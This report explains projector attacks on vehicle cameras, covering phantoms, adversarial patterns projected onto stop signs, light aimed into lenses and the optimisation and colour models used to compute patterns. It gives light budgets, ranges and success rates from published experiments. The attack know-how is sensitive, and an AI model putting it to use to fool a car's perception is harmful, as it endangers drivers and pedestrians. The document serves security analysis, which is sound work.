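# Projector attacks on vehicle cameras: how they work and how likely they are to succeed on real roads

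## What a projected-image attack is

A projected-image attack uses a light projector to make a vehicle's vision software misread its surroundings. The attacker projects an image onto the tarmac, a wall, a traffic sign or another car, or directly into the vehicle's camera. The software detects an object that is not there or misses a real one. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle's computers, because the false image enters through the camera as ordinary light.

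This report covers self-driving cars and cars with a driver-assistance system (ADAS), which warns the driver or controls part of the driving while a human stays responsible. Nearly all of these cars have cameras, and some tasks require one because, for example, radar cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that thirteen use cameras to read signs.

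Security researchers have demonstrated projector attacks in laboratories, on private roads and against commercial cars, and several of their papers report success rates close to 100%. How well these rates predict results on real roads depends on what the researchers counted as a success, which depends on how a car processes an image between the camera lens and the brakes.

### From the camera to the brakes

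Light from the scene passes through the lens onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements under a mosaic of colour filters. The sensor turns the light at each point into a number. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, removes noise and rescales the picture. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this process, points out that the number at each point rises with the light an object emits or reflects. The number doesn't record where the light came from, so red paint in daylight and red light from a projector can produce the same pixel.

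The finished image goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. For example, it might draw a box in the upper right of a frame and label it "stop sign" with a score of 0.93. Detectors also produce boxes with low scores, so the software discards any box below a set confidence threshold. In *SLAP* (2021), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used the threshold at which each network did best on a standard benchmark. This was 0.4 for one network and 0.6 for another, so a stop sign that scored 0.5 would count as detected with the first network but not with the second.

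One frame rarely decides anything in a full driving system. Detectors make occasional mistakes without any attacker, so a tracking step links the boxes from frame to frame and filters out the blips. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. For each known object the software predicts a position in the next frame from its past position and speed, then looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction. Two settings govern the bookkeeping:

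- The software opens a new track only after the detector has found the object in *H* consecutive frames.
- It deletes a track only after *R* frames without a matching box.

A common recommendation sets *H* to 0.2 times the frame rate and *R* to twice the frame rate, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. At those settings, a false object must last a fifth of a second before the tracker reports it to the rest of the system, while an object already being tracked must vanish for two seconds before the tracker drops it. Tracking still depends on the detector, and *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) describes how bad detections can break one real track into fragments or start spurious ones.

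Planning software takes the tracked objects, predicts where they will go and chooses a path and speed. Control software turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) stress that each stage relies on the output of the one before, so an error at the start can affect how the vehicle drives. Many vehicles combine the camera with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This should help against a flat picture, which has no depth to measure, but only if the software lets the other sensor's readings affect its decisions.

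Some test platforms use far fewer steps to turn a camera image into a steering command. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small research cars in which a network uses the lower half of each frame to predict a single target point on the road, and a simple controller converts that point into a steering angle. These cars have no object tracker or second sensor, so a projection that steers one has passed fewer checks than it might face in a production vehicle.

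### Three routes for projected light

A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of an object, with no depth, that the software treats as real. An attacker might project a picture of a pedestrian onto the lane ahead, and a car might brake for it, as a Tesla did in a test by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues in *Phantom of the ADAS*. The detector has learned to respond to the outline and colours of a person, so the picture needs no special mathematical design. A phantom can also be a flat marking, such as the false lane lines that Nguyen and colleagues projected onto their test track. A digital billboard can produce a phantom without a projector by showing a stop sign inside an advertisement.

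In one kind of attack, the attacker projects an adversarial pattern onto a real object. The pattern is computed to make a particular network fail, and it need not look like anything. On a stop sign, it might appear as blotches of coloured light. A driver would still recognise the sign, but the detector might return no stop-sign box above its confidence threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues built their attack this way. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends the idea to the curved surfaces of vehicles and traffic cones.

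**Light into the camera lens.** When a camera points near the sun, pale polygons called ghosts often appear in the picture, some way from the sun itself, because a little of the light bounces between the lens's glass elements before reaching the sensor. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, found that a projector aimed at the lens can put a whole picture inside a ghost. In one example, the camera records a stop sign in a scene that contains none, and a detector labels it as a stop sign. The attack uses ghosts because a projector aimed at the lens could otherwise lay its picture over an object only by standing in front of that object. Automatic exposure can make the ghost more visible, because the camera darkens the rest of the scene in response to the projector's bright light.

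These routes fail for different reasons. A phantom has to look enough like a real object on whatever surface it is projected onto. A pattern on a sign has to keep its colours accurate enough to cause an error in the network. Ambient light, the light already falling on the sign from the sun, sky, street lamps or headlights, makes this harder. An attacker who shines light into the lens needs no surface, but has to keep the light aimed at a small lens that may be moving.

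### Hiding and appearing

A *hiding attack* makes the software miss or misclassify a real object. An *appearing attack* makes it report an object that is not there. Phantoms are suited to appearing attacks, patterns on real objects mostly to hiding attacks, and light projected into the lens can do either. Terms vary between papers. Man and colleagues write of "creation" and "alteration" attacks, and their alteration of a stop sign into a yield sign counts as a hiding attack here because the software misclassifies the real sign.

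The dangers also differ. Hiding a stop sign may cause a car to drive through a junction without stopping, while projecting an image of a pedestrian may make it brake hard in front of following traffic.

The same success rate can have different consequences for hiding and appearing attacks. With the tracker settings above, creating a false object takes only six consistent frames, whereas erasing an object that the software already follows takes sixty. Commercial sign readers can widen the gap. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

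### Why projectors replaced stickers in some of this research

In most earlier physical attacks, researchers computed a pattern, printed it on a sticker or poster and fixed it to a sign. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), which concerns software that estimates distance from a single camera, sorts physical attacks into patches, camouflage and projection. Of the three, only projection can be done without handling the target.

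Lovisotto and colleagues saw timing as the larger advantage of projection. A sticker on a stop sign affects every vehicle that passes, which they compare to removing the sign, and it stays there for passengers, police or road crews to notice. An attacker with a projector can switch the pattern on as one chosen vehicle approaches and off afterwards, leaving nothing on the sign. Nassi and colleagues make similar claims for phantoms and add that phantoms require neither special expertise nor knowledge of the attacked model.

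Stickers are also less effective once printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches for five objects, including a cup and a car small enough for a laboratory bench. The patches cut the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when added to the image digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed and stuck on. The printed colours did not match the digital ones, and the camera added noise. A projector does not remove these problems, but it lets an attacker change the pattern without printing a new one.

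A projector leaves no trace on the sign, but witnesses can see the light while it shines. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) compare several physical attacks and rate the projected stop-sign pattern as adjustable, triggerable and remote, but not stealthy, which is one reason they turned to infrared light. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign, but somebody still has to bring equipment to the roadside and leave it there or wait beside it, unless the attacker flies the projector on a drone or takes over a billboard.

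That equipment needs electrical power and a clear line of sight to the target. The target needs a surface that is large enough and reflects light well, which rules out much of a bicycle and makes dark paint a poor choice. Biton and colleagues also assume that the target is stationary, like a sign or a parked car. A moving car is harder to target because the pattern has to follow it. Above all, the projection has to be bright enough to show up against the existing light.

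### Measures of light

A *lumen* is the unit of the total visible light a source emits. A *lux* is the unit of light falling on a surface, equal to one lumen per square metre. If a projector spreads its light evenly and all of it lands on the target area, then

illuminance in lux = light output in lumens ÷ area in square metres.

A 2,000-lumen projector gives 2,000 lux when its light covers one square metre, but only 500 lux when it covers four. Lovisotto and colleagues put ordinary office lighting at about 500 lux and a sunny day at about 18,000. Their 2,000-lumen example would show a good picture in the office but hardly any in the sun. Judging an attack therefore requires knowing the size of the lit area and the ambient light on it, as well as the projector's lumens.

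### What counts as success

A *white-box* attacker knows the internals of the attacked network, while a *black-box* attacker does not. One attack can combine the two. The better-informed attacker in Man and colleagues' work knows the classifier completely but treats the camera as a black box. Commercial systems are closed, so an outsider will usually compute a pattern against a public network and hope that it also works on the product. *Transfer* is the success of a pattern computed for one network against a different one. *CAPAA* (2025) starts from the observation that projector patterns made for a single image classifier often fail against others, and *VIPA* (2026) adds the problem of a camera that changes position. Phantoms avoid part of this difficulty because a picture of a pedestrian contains nothing specific to one network.

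Studies usually report the *frame-level success rate*, the share of video frames in which the software gives the wrong output the attacker wants. For example, Lovisotto and colleagues report that a stop sign went undetected in over 99% of frames. This rate includes any frames in which the network would have missed the sign anyway, so readers also need the miss rate without the projector. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this and found that one of their four networks occasionally missed the unaltered sign.

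Other papers report how far the confidence score fell, which is not a success rate. A 50% fall from 0.98 leaves 0.49, and whether the detector still reports the object depends on its confidence threshold.

*System-level success* means a wrong display, warning or manoeuvre by the whole vehicle system, not only a misread camera frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured it for stop signs as the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. In their simulated drives, printed attacks that fooled detectors in up to 71% of frames still caused no violations.

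Suppose the software is already tracking a car, and a projected pattern hides that car in 99% of frames, with failures falling at random. The chance of hiding it for sixty frames in a row is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 90% per frame, the chance drops to roughly 0.2%. Real failures cluster, so these figures are not forecasts. The attack is much more likely to succeed if the pattern is on before the software first registers the car. The detector must then find the car in six consecutive frames to open a track, which would almost never happen by chance at a 99% hiding rate.

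A reported "99% success" usually means that one network got 99% of camera frames wrong at the distances and light levels the experimenters chose. It doesn't measure how often those conditions occur on real roads, whether the pattern works on a network the attacker has never seen, or whether the car does anything wrong as a result.

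## How projected patterns are computed and what optics allows

A projector can add light to a surface but can't take any away. When a pattern falls on a stop sign, the camera records paint lit by two sources at once, the projector and the ambient light. For each point on the sign, and separately for red, green and blue, a good approximation is

recorded brightness = exposure × reflectance × (ambient light + projected light).

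Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the surface sends back towards the camera. The camera has a maximum reading, and any brighter point gets that maximum.

The paint limits which colours the attacker can produce. Suppose white paint reflects 80% of every colour, while red paint reflects 60% of red light but only 5% of green and blue. Suppose also that ambient light supplies one unit of each colour and the projector can add up to 6.7 units of each. Full blue light from the projector raises the blue reflected by the white letters from 0.8 to about 6.2 units, so they turn strongly blue. On the red background, it raises the blue from 0.05 to only about 0.4 units. The background also reflects 0.6 units of red from the ambient light, so it shifts towards purple but stays more red than blue.

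Lovisotto and colleagues found the same split on a real stop sign. The projector could give the white parts blue tones, but it only changed the red parts to other shades of red. A printed sticker is much less restricted because it can cover either part with black or white.

### Predicting the recorded colours

A pattern computed without regard to this mixing would contain colours that the sign can't show. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts the result of a projection:

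O = P(S, P_image).

S is the camera's picture of the sign under ambient light, P_image is the picture sent to the projector, and O is the camera's picture of the sign with the projection on it. The function P links the three and depends on the projector's strength and distance, the ambient light, the camera's exposure, and the colour and material of the sign.

Measuring all of those separately would take a long time, and an attacker may be unable to measure some of them. The researchers instead projected sample colours onto the sign, filmed the results, and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. The network does not model the optics explicitly. It learned how one sign responded to one projector at one light level, so a large change in any of these requires new samples. The camera mattered less, since the researchers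 collected the samples with a webcam and the attack still worked when filmed with a phone.

### Computing the pattern

The program improves the projected picture in small steps. At each step, it uses the colour model to predict how the lit sign would look, places that sign in a road scene and runs the detector on the scene. Both the colour model and the detector are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change in each projected colour would change the detector's score. It then adjusts the colours to lower the score and repeats the process.

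The full quantity that Lovisotto and colleagues minimise is

average of J( f( t + m · P(x, w) ) ) + λ‖P(x, w) − x‖ₚ + TV(w).

In this formula *x* is the picture of the sign, *w* the projected pattern, *f* the detector, *t* a background scene, and *m* a change in the sign's apparent size or angle. The formula has three terms:

- The detection term, J, measures how strongly the network still reports a stop sign. For an object detector, it is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes. For a sign classifier, a simpler network that receives only a cropped picture of the sign, it is the probability of the label "stop".
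- The middle term measures how far the lit sign departs from its normal appearance. The number λ sets how much this counts.
- TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern. It penalises fine detail, which a camera would blur away.

The last two terms restrict the first, because a gentle, smooth pattern cannot lower the score as much. The researchers also built the pattern from coarse squares of uniform colour, so that its detail would not be lost when the sign looks small in the picture.

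The final values of this formula show that brighter ambient light makes the attack harder. When ambient light increased from 120 to 600 lux, the value rose from 0.09 to 1.80 for YOLOv3, a widely used fast object detector, and from 0.01 to 9.12 for one of the sign classifiers. These values were calculated before anybody filmed the attack.

Poor colour prediction can't explain the rise. The colour model's error was about 1% per channel or less at every light level, and it was smallest at 600 lux, probably because the projector changed the colours less there. The colours the projector could produce in the brighter room were too weak to fool the networks reliably.

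### Averaging over viewing conditions

An approaching car sees a sign from a changing distance and angle, and a pattern computed for a single photograph often stops working when the picture changes slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced what became the standard remedy, *expectation over transformation*. "Expectation" is the mathematical term for an average. Their method looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

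the average, over random transformations t, of log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)).

The first part is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, *y*. The second part subtracts a penalty for the visible difference between the altered object and the original, *x*. Each transformation *t* is a random change such as a rotation, a shift, a different distance or added camera noise. The program draws new transformations at every step, so the pattern can't depend on the details of any one view.

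Athalye and colleagues tested the method with 3D-printed objects, which they photographed from many viewpoints. A network labelled their altered turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. The method worked less well on a baseball, which the network labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten.

The average covers only the conditions that the researchers chose to include. Athalye and colleagues approximated the range of physical conditions because, they acknowledge, describing it exactly would require a perfect model of the physics. Lovisotto and colleagues varied the road background, the viewing angle by up to 30 degrees either way, the sign's rotation by up to 5 degrees, and its size from 25 to 90 pixels. They also varied brightness by up to 13 steps, or about 5% of the camera's scale of 0 to 255.

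That narrow brightness range covers a passing cloud or a small difference between cameras, but not the change from dusk to midday. The researchers therefore computed separate patterns for different indoor light levels. They suggest that an attacker could prepare several patterns and switch between them as the light changes, although this wouldn't help at light levels where no pattern is strong enough.

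Athalye and colleagues found that making an object's pattern robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. A larger change makes a printed pattern more conspicuous. A projector needs more light to produce a larger change, so a pattern that must work from many angles will tend to fail at a lower level of ambient light than one designed for a single view.

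The same averaging can cover networks as well as views. *CAPAA* combines the calculations for several image classifiers to find one pattern that fools them all.

### Which objects can take a pattern

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe a similar method called OPAD. Where Lovisotto and colleagues trained a network to learn the whole effect of a projection, OPAD splits it into parts with a physical meaning. At each point on the object,

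g = V · M(f) + b.

The three numbers in *f* are the red, green and blue values sent to the projector, each between 0 and 1. M is the projector's response, which is needed because doubling the input value doesn't double the light. V is a three-by-three table of numbers that describes how the surface and camera turn projected red, green and blue into recorded red, green and blue. The offset *b* is the background light's contribution, and *g* is the colour the camera records.

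This form can be used to work out which colours the attacker can produce. All the possible inputs *f* fill a cube. M stretches the cube into a box, V skews the box, and *b* moves it. The resulting solid contains every colour the camera could record at that point. To keep its calculation inside this solid, OPAD converts any colour that falls outside it back into projector values and cuts them off at 0 or 1.

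A large solid gives the attacker many recorded colours to choose from. But on some surfaces the solid is almost flat, because different projected colours produce nearly the same recorded colour. Gnanasambandam and colleagues cite a bright red shirt, whose red is already too strong, and an apple, whose skin reflects the light. They describe this as a limit of the optics that a better algorithm would not remove.

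In their experiments, success depended much more on the object than on the classifier. They tried to make two image classifiers give four everyday objects particular wrong labels, and succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts. All 16 attempts on a cardigan worked, but only 8 of 16 worked on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. By classifier, 17 of 32 attempts succeeded on one and 14 of 32 on the other. These attempts were harder than a typical hiding attack, which can succeed with any wrong answer.

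OPAD's detailed colour modelling also helped. When the target was a book, OPAD produced the chosen label in 10 of 15 attempts, compared with 3 of 15 for an earlier method that applied a single colour correction to the whole scene.

The geometric theory from Gnanasambandam and colleagues explains well why a cardigan is easier to attack than a mug, but it can't predict a success rate for a real detector. It assumes a classifier that draws one straight boundary between two classes, and the networks in their experiments are far more complicated. Their claim that the theory shows exactly which objects can be attacked is therefore too strong.

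The OPAD paper says the attack cannot be made unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive losses in the projector and at the surface. OPAD also starts by lighting the whole object with a uniform grey, so that the pattern can darken parts of the object by dimming that light, as well as brighten others. A passer-by would see that the object was lit even before the pattern appeared. The paper's "clean" comparison pictures include this uniform light, so they understate how different the attacked object looks from its normal state.

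Biton and colleagues' program learns its pattern on the real target. It projects a pattern, photographs the result, updates the pattern and projects it again. Each photograph includes the effects of the surface, the room light and the camera, so the program accounts for them without a colour model. The drawback is that the projector has to shine a changing pattern on the target throughout learning.

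Learning this way is also noisy. Biton and colleagues photographed a still scene every 30 seconds in a laboratory with constant lighting, and on average 78% of pixels changed from one picture to the next. Outdoors, the detector's confidence fluctuated during learning instead of falling steadily.

### The light budget

Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 800 lux of white projected light on their sign. The ratio of this light to the ambient light is a simple measure of how far the projector can change the sign's appearance. The table gives this ratio for four of the ambient light levels they mention. The fourth column is one plus the ratio, and the last column gives the projected light needed to match the ratio in the first row.

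| Ambient light | Where it occurs | Projected ÷ ambient | Greatest brightening | Projected light needed for a ratio of 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | Dimmest indoor test | 6.7 | 7.7 times | 800 lux |
| 400 lux | Clear day at sunrise or sunset | 2.0 | 3.0 times | 2,700 lux |
| 600 lux | Brightest indoor test | 1.3 | 2.3 times | 4,000 lux |
| 18,000 lux | Sunny day | 0.04 | 1.04 times | 120,000 lux |

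These ratios apply to the brightest white areas of a projection. Coloured and dim areas receive less light, so most of a real pattern has lower ratios.

On a sunny day, the projector could brighten the sign by only about 4%, which the detector would barely register. The change is at most 11 steps on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, less than the 13-step random variation that the researchers built into their calculation.

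Keeping the ratio of 6.7 in sunlight would take 18,000 × 800 ÷ 120 = 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times the projected light in the experiment. The sign was 60 centimetres across, so this would require about 43,000 lumens even with no wasted light. Lovisotto and colleagues put common office projectors at 2,000 to 3,000 lumens and high-end models at tens of thousands.

In practice, much of the projector's light misses the sign. The experimenters measured their projector's output at about 2,200 lumens. With 800 lux at the sign, no more than about 290 lumens, or 13%, can have landed on it. If the same share missed in sunlight, the attack would need a projector that emits about 330,000 lumens.

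The attack worked well at a ratio of 6.7, but that isn't a proven minimum. At 600 lux, where the ratio was only 1.3, one of the four networks still missed the sign in most frames. Keeping a ratio of 1.3 at 18,000 lux would take 24,000 lux of projected light, or about 8,600 lumens if no light were wasted and 66,000 if the same share were wasted as in the experiment. Even 18,000 lux is low for a sunny day. A surface in direct midday sun can receive around 100,000 lux, which would raise all of these requirements more than fivefold. A daytime attack therefore isn't physically ruled out, but it would need far more light than the published experiment used.

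Attacks are much easier at dusk. Lovisotto et al. and *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* both suggest that attacks are feasible below about 400 lux, a level found near sunrise or sunset or on dark overcast days. An ordinary overcast midday is usually brighter, at over 1,000 lux.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary headlights made a negligible difference in their driving test, but they expect high beams to spoil the projected colours and weaken the attack.

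### Distance from the projector

A projector's *throw ratio* is its distance from the surface divided by the width of the picture. With a throw ratio of 3, the picture is one metre wide at three metres and two metres wide at six. Its height doubles as well, so the same light covers four times the area. For a fixed throw ratio, illuminance therefore falls with the square of the distance:

lux at distance D = lux at 1 metre ÷ D².

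Lovisotto and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how far away an attacker could stand. Assuming that the attack requires 800 lux when ambient light is 120 lux, they calculated a maximum range of about 7.5 metres for a 5,000-lumen projector and 13 metres for a 12,000-lumen one, both with throw ratios of about 3. A rough check that assumes a square picture gives 7.3 and 11.7 metres, so the estimates are reasonable. But they were calculated from product specifications, and the projector in the experiments stood only two metres from the sign.

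The estimates also assume dim light. The required illuminance rises in proportion to the ambient light, so the maximum range is inversely proportional to the square root of the ambient light. At 600 lux, the same two projectors could maintain the ratio of 6.7 only up to about 3.4 and 5.8 metres from the sign. At 18,000 lux, those distances would fall to about 0.6 and 1.1 metres.

A narrower beam spreads its light more slowly and reaches further, as Lovisotto and colleagues note. It also has to be aimed more accurately.

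These ranges don't measure how far away the car can be. From farther away, a lit sign's surface looks just as bright but fills fewer pixels, and the pattern's detail eventually disappears. Gnanasambandam and colleagues saw this with a projection that made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a 60 speed-limit sign. The attack still worked after they moved the camera by 30 degrees, but the classifier recognised the stop sign again when they zoomed out too far.

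### Exposure

A camera shortens its exposure in bright surroundings. In the experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues, the automatic exposure time fell from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. A shorter exposure reduces the recorded ambient and projected light by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But the same 800 lux from the projector added only about a quarter as much to the recorded image in the brighter room.

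When the researchers projected a new colour, the camera took a few frames to adjust and give a stable reading. They allowed for this while collecting their samples, so their model predicts the settled colour. For the first few frames after an attacker switches on a pattern, the camera would record colours that the model didn't predict. A tracker that opens a track after six consecutive detections might register the sign in that time.

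Very high camera sensitivity can also make a pattern fail. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern for a camera set to ISO 800. It still worked from ISO 200 to 1600 but failed at 3200, where many pixels had reached their maximum reading, so extra light from the projector couldn't change them.

### Surface, angle and alignment

Dark paint absorbs the same share of projected and ambient light, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. But the rest of the scene sets the camera's exposure. At a ratio of 6.7, a surface that reflects 10% of the light becomes 7.7 times brighter, which makes it only about as bright as white paint lit by ambient light alone. The attacker therefore has a much smaller range of recorded colours to work with.

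Biton and colleagues tested the effect of colour with six cups that differed only in colour. A projected pattern cut the detector's confidence by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, but by 78% on the green cup, 46% on the orange and 45% on the blue. The tests took place close up in a dim room, at 100 lux, so the attack was weaker on the green, orange and blue cups even under favourable lighting.

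Lovisotto and colleagues consider traffic signs easy targets because they reflect so much light, whereas Gnanasambandam and colleagues list reflective objects among the hardest. They probably mean different kinds of reflection. A surface that reflects much of the projected light in its intended colours helps the attacker, while glare hides the colours and can push pixel values to their maximum.

With a hollow object such as a bicycle, most of the light simply passes through the frame.

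**Curved surfaces.** A flat picture stretches and bends when it lands on a car or a traffic cone. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* adds a geometric step to the colour model to predict this. The researchers projected a checkerboard onto a model car and marked where the checkerboard's corners landed. They used the matching points to compute a smooth warp, called a thin-plate spline, which moves each marked point to its new position and bends the picture in between. The program applies the warp before it predicts the colours.

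The warp depends on the camera's position, so the researchers needed pictures from several angles. Even a perfect warp can't show the camera a part of the pattern that wraps around the side of the car and out of view. This made the attack weaker from one side in their tests.

**Viewing angle.** *VIPA* handles changes of view with a three-dimensional model of the whole scene. The model represents the shape and material of each surface, the direction of the projector's light and the background light, so it can predict what a camera would see from viewpoints where none has been placed. The direction of the light matters because a beam that hits a surface at 60 degrees from head-on covers twice the area and delivers half the lux.

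Patterns computed from more views were much more effective. The researchers computed patterns for three indoor scenes and tested them with image classifiers from 20 new viewpoints. Patterns computed from one view caused a wrong label in 51% of trials, compared with 91% for patterns computed from 18 views. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, using 18 views instead of one raised the success rate from 10% to 51%. This is strong evidence that computing patterns from many views makes the attack less sensitive to viewing angle, at least for a still object the attacker has already photographed from many sides.

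**Alignment.** Movement is harder to deal with. *VIPA* assumes that the object stays still from the first photograph to the final projection. It reports that even a slight accidental movement could misplace the pattern, and often forced the researchers to restart the experiment. Each pattern took 45 minutes to an hour to prepare, so they couldn't compute a new one whenever something moved.

In the averaging formula used by Lovisotto and colleagues, the change of view *m* applies to the sign and the pattern together, as if the pattern were painted on. This suits a moving car and a steady projector, but it doesn't cover this kind of error, where the pattern slides across the sign because the projector shakes or the wind moves the post.

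The projector must be aimed more precisely as its distance from the sign grows. Each square in the pattern was about 24 millimetres wide on the sign. From two metres away, turning the projector by 0.7 degrees would shift the pattern by one square. From 13 metres, the longest range calculated, a turn of 0.1 degrees would be enough.

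## Indoor experiments on object detectors

In a laboratory, researchers can set the ambient light, fix the projector in place and film the same object with the projection on and off. These controls make a laboratory the best place to find out whether a pattern causes a network's error and which conditions the effect depends on. Most success rates near 100% come from laboratory tests.

### A stop sign at five light levels

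Lovisotto and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in a lecture theatre, with a real stop sign two metres from the projector. They tested five light levels: 120 lux with the ceiling lights slightly dimmed, 180 lux with the room's normal lighting, and 300, 440 and 600 lux with an added floodlight pointed at the sign. They computed new patterns for each level and filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side.

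Each pattern targeted one of four networks. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors. Mask R-CNN is the slower of the two, and it first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies what is in them. Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN are sign classifiers. For these, the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand and used a tracking program to follow it through the video, so the classifiers did not have to find the sign.

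The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed the sign while the projector displayed the pattern made for that network. The second column gives the ratio of projected to ambient light, based on the 800 lux the projector delivered when displaying white.

| Ambient light | Projected ÷ ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
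| 180 lux | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

These figures come from the paper's transfer test. Its defence test gives mostly higher rates for the two sign classifiers, such as 56.5% instead of 48.0% for Gtsrb-CNN at 300 lux, but the difference doesn't change the overall conclusion.

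At 120 lux, the attack worked almost every time on all four networks. It became less effective in brighter light, but the light level at which this happened differed between networks, so no single cutoff applies to all four. Success against Mask R-CNN fell from 91% at 180 lux to 14% at 300 lux. YOLOv3 still missed the sign in nearly every frame at 300 lux, but in only half of them at 440 lux.

Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window. A projector can recolour the face of a sign but not change its outline, which may explain why this network was harder to fool. Attacks on it were also less successful at short range, where the sign fills more of the picture. Mask R-CNN was slower than YOLOv3, taking about 300 milliseconds per frame compared with about 22.

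Each percentage in the table is based on at least 3,438 frames. These frames are weaker evidence than the same number of independent images would be, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and all the frames show the same sign. The small differences between networks at 120 lux are therefore probably not meaningful, but the fall from 91% to 14% is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

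Another weakness of the classifier results is that Lovisotto and colleagues reported the networks' miss rates for the unaltered sign at 180 lux, and the floodlit tests may have been harder. At 180 lux, only Lisa-CNN missed the unaltered sign, and only occasionally. With a pattern made for YOLOv3, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 2.5% of frames at 300 lux but in 40.3% at 440 lux. Brighter light should not make that pattern sixteen times as effective. Something else, perhaps glare from the floodlight, probably caused many of those misses, so the 43.7% for Gtsrb-CNN's own pattern is likely to overstate the attack.

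The object detectors pass the same check. At 440 lux, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 49.5% of frames with a pattern made for it and in at most 5.4% with patterns made for other networks, so most of the misses with its own pattern must come from the pattern itself.

### Patterns tested on other networks

An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses has to rely on transfer, which is when a pattern made for one network also fools another. To measure transfer, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the videos of each pattern through the networks it was not made for. They also sent frames to Google Vision, an online service that labels the objects in a picture and whose internals are secret.

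| Pattern made for | Tested on | 120 lux | 180 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 32.0% | 0.1% |
| YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | 73.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | Google Vision | 100.0% | 98.9% | 65.9% | 16.7% |
| YOLOv3 | Google Vision | 100.0% | 90.6% | 72.3% | 23.7% |

A pattern made for one detector can fail against another at light levels where it still works on the first. At 180 lux, the pattern made for YOLOv3 defeated YOLOv3 in 99.9% of frames but Mask R-CNN in only 4%. Patterns made for Mask R-CNN transferred better to YOLOv3, and Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that patterns made for a more complex network carry over better. With only two detectors compared, this is a plausible guess.

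Patterns made for the detectors hardly affected the sign classifiers in dim light. At 120 lux, Gtsrb-CNN recognised the sign in every frame with either detector's pattern, and Lisa-CNN missed it in 16% to 22% of frames.

Lovisotto and colleagues also trained new copies of Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN from scratch, with no defence against attacks. None of the patterns had a measurable effect on the new copies, which had a miss rate of 0.0% at all five light levels. The original patterns had evidently exploited weaknesses specific to the two networks they were tested on first. The researchers remark elsewhere that those networks had seen too little variety in training. A near-perfect attack success rate against such a network is weak evidence that the attack would work on a product that the manufacturer retrains with each software update.

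The best evidence to the contrary comes from tests on Google Vision. The researchers set a very low threshold, counting the sign as detected if the service gave it a confidence above 0.01. At 120 lux, both detectors' patterns still made the service miss the sign every time.

However, this test was small and used favourable distances. It sampled one frame per second, giving at most about 150 frames per pattern at 120 lux. It also excluded distances beyond six metres, because Google Vision missed most stop signs at that range even without a projection. At 600 lux, Google Vision missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames across the four patterns. The Mask R-CNN pattern reached 16.7%, although it fooled Mask R-CNN itself in only 0.4% of frames. Some of these misses would probably have happened without the projection. Google Vision is also a general labelling service, so its results don't show how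 a car's sign reader would perform.

### A curved target

*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* tested projections on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, a harder target than a stop sign, which is flat, pale in places and made to reflect light. The paper also proposes attacks on traffic cones, but its experiments covered only the car.

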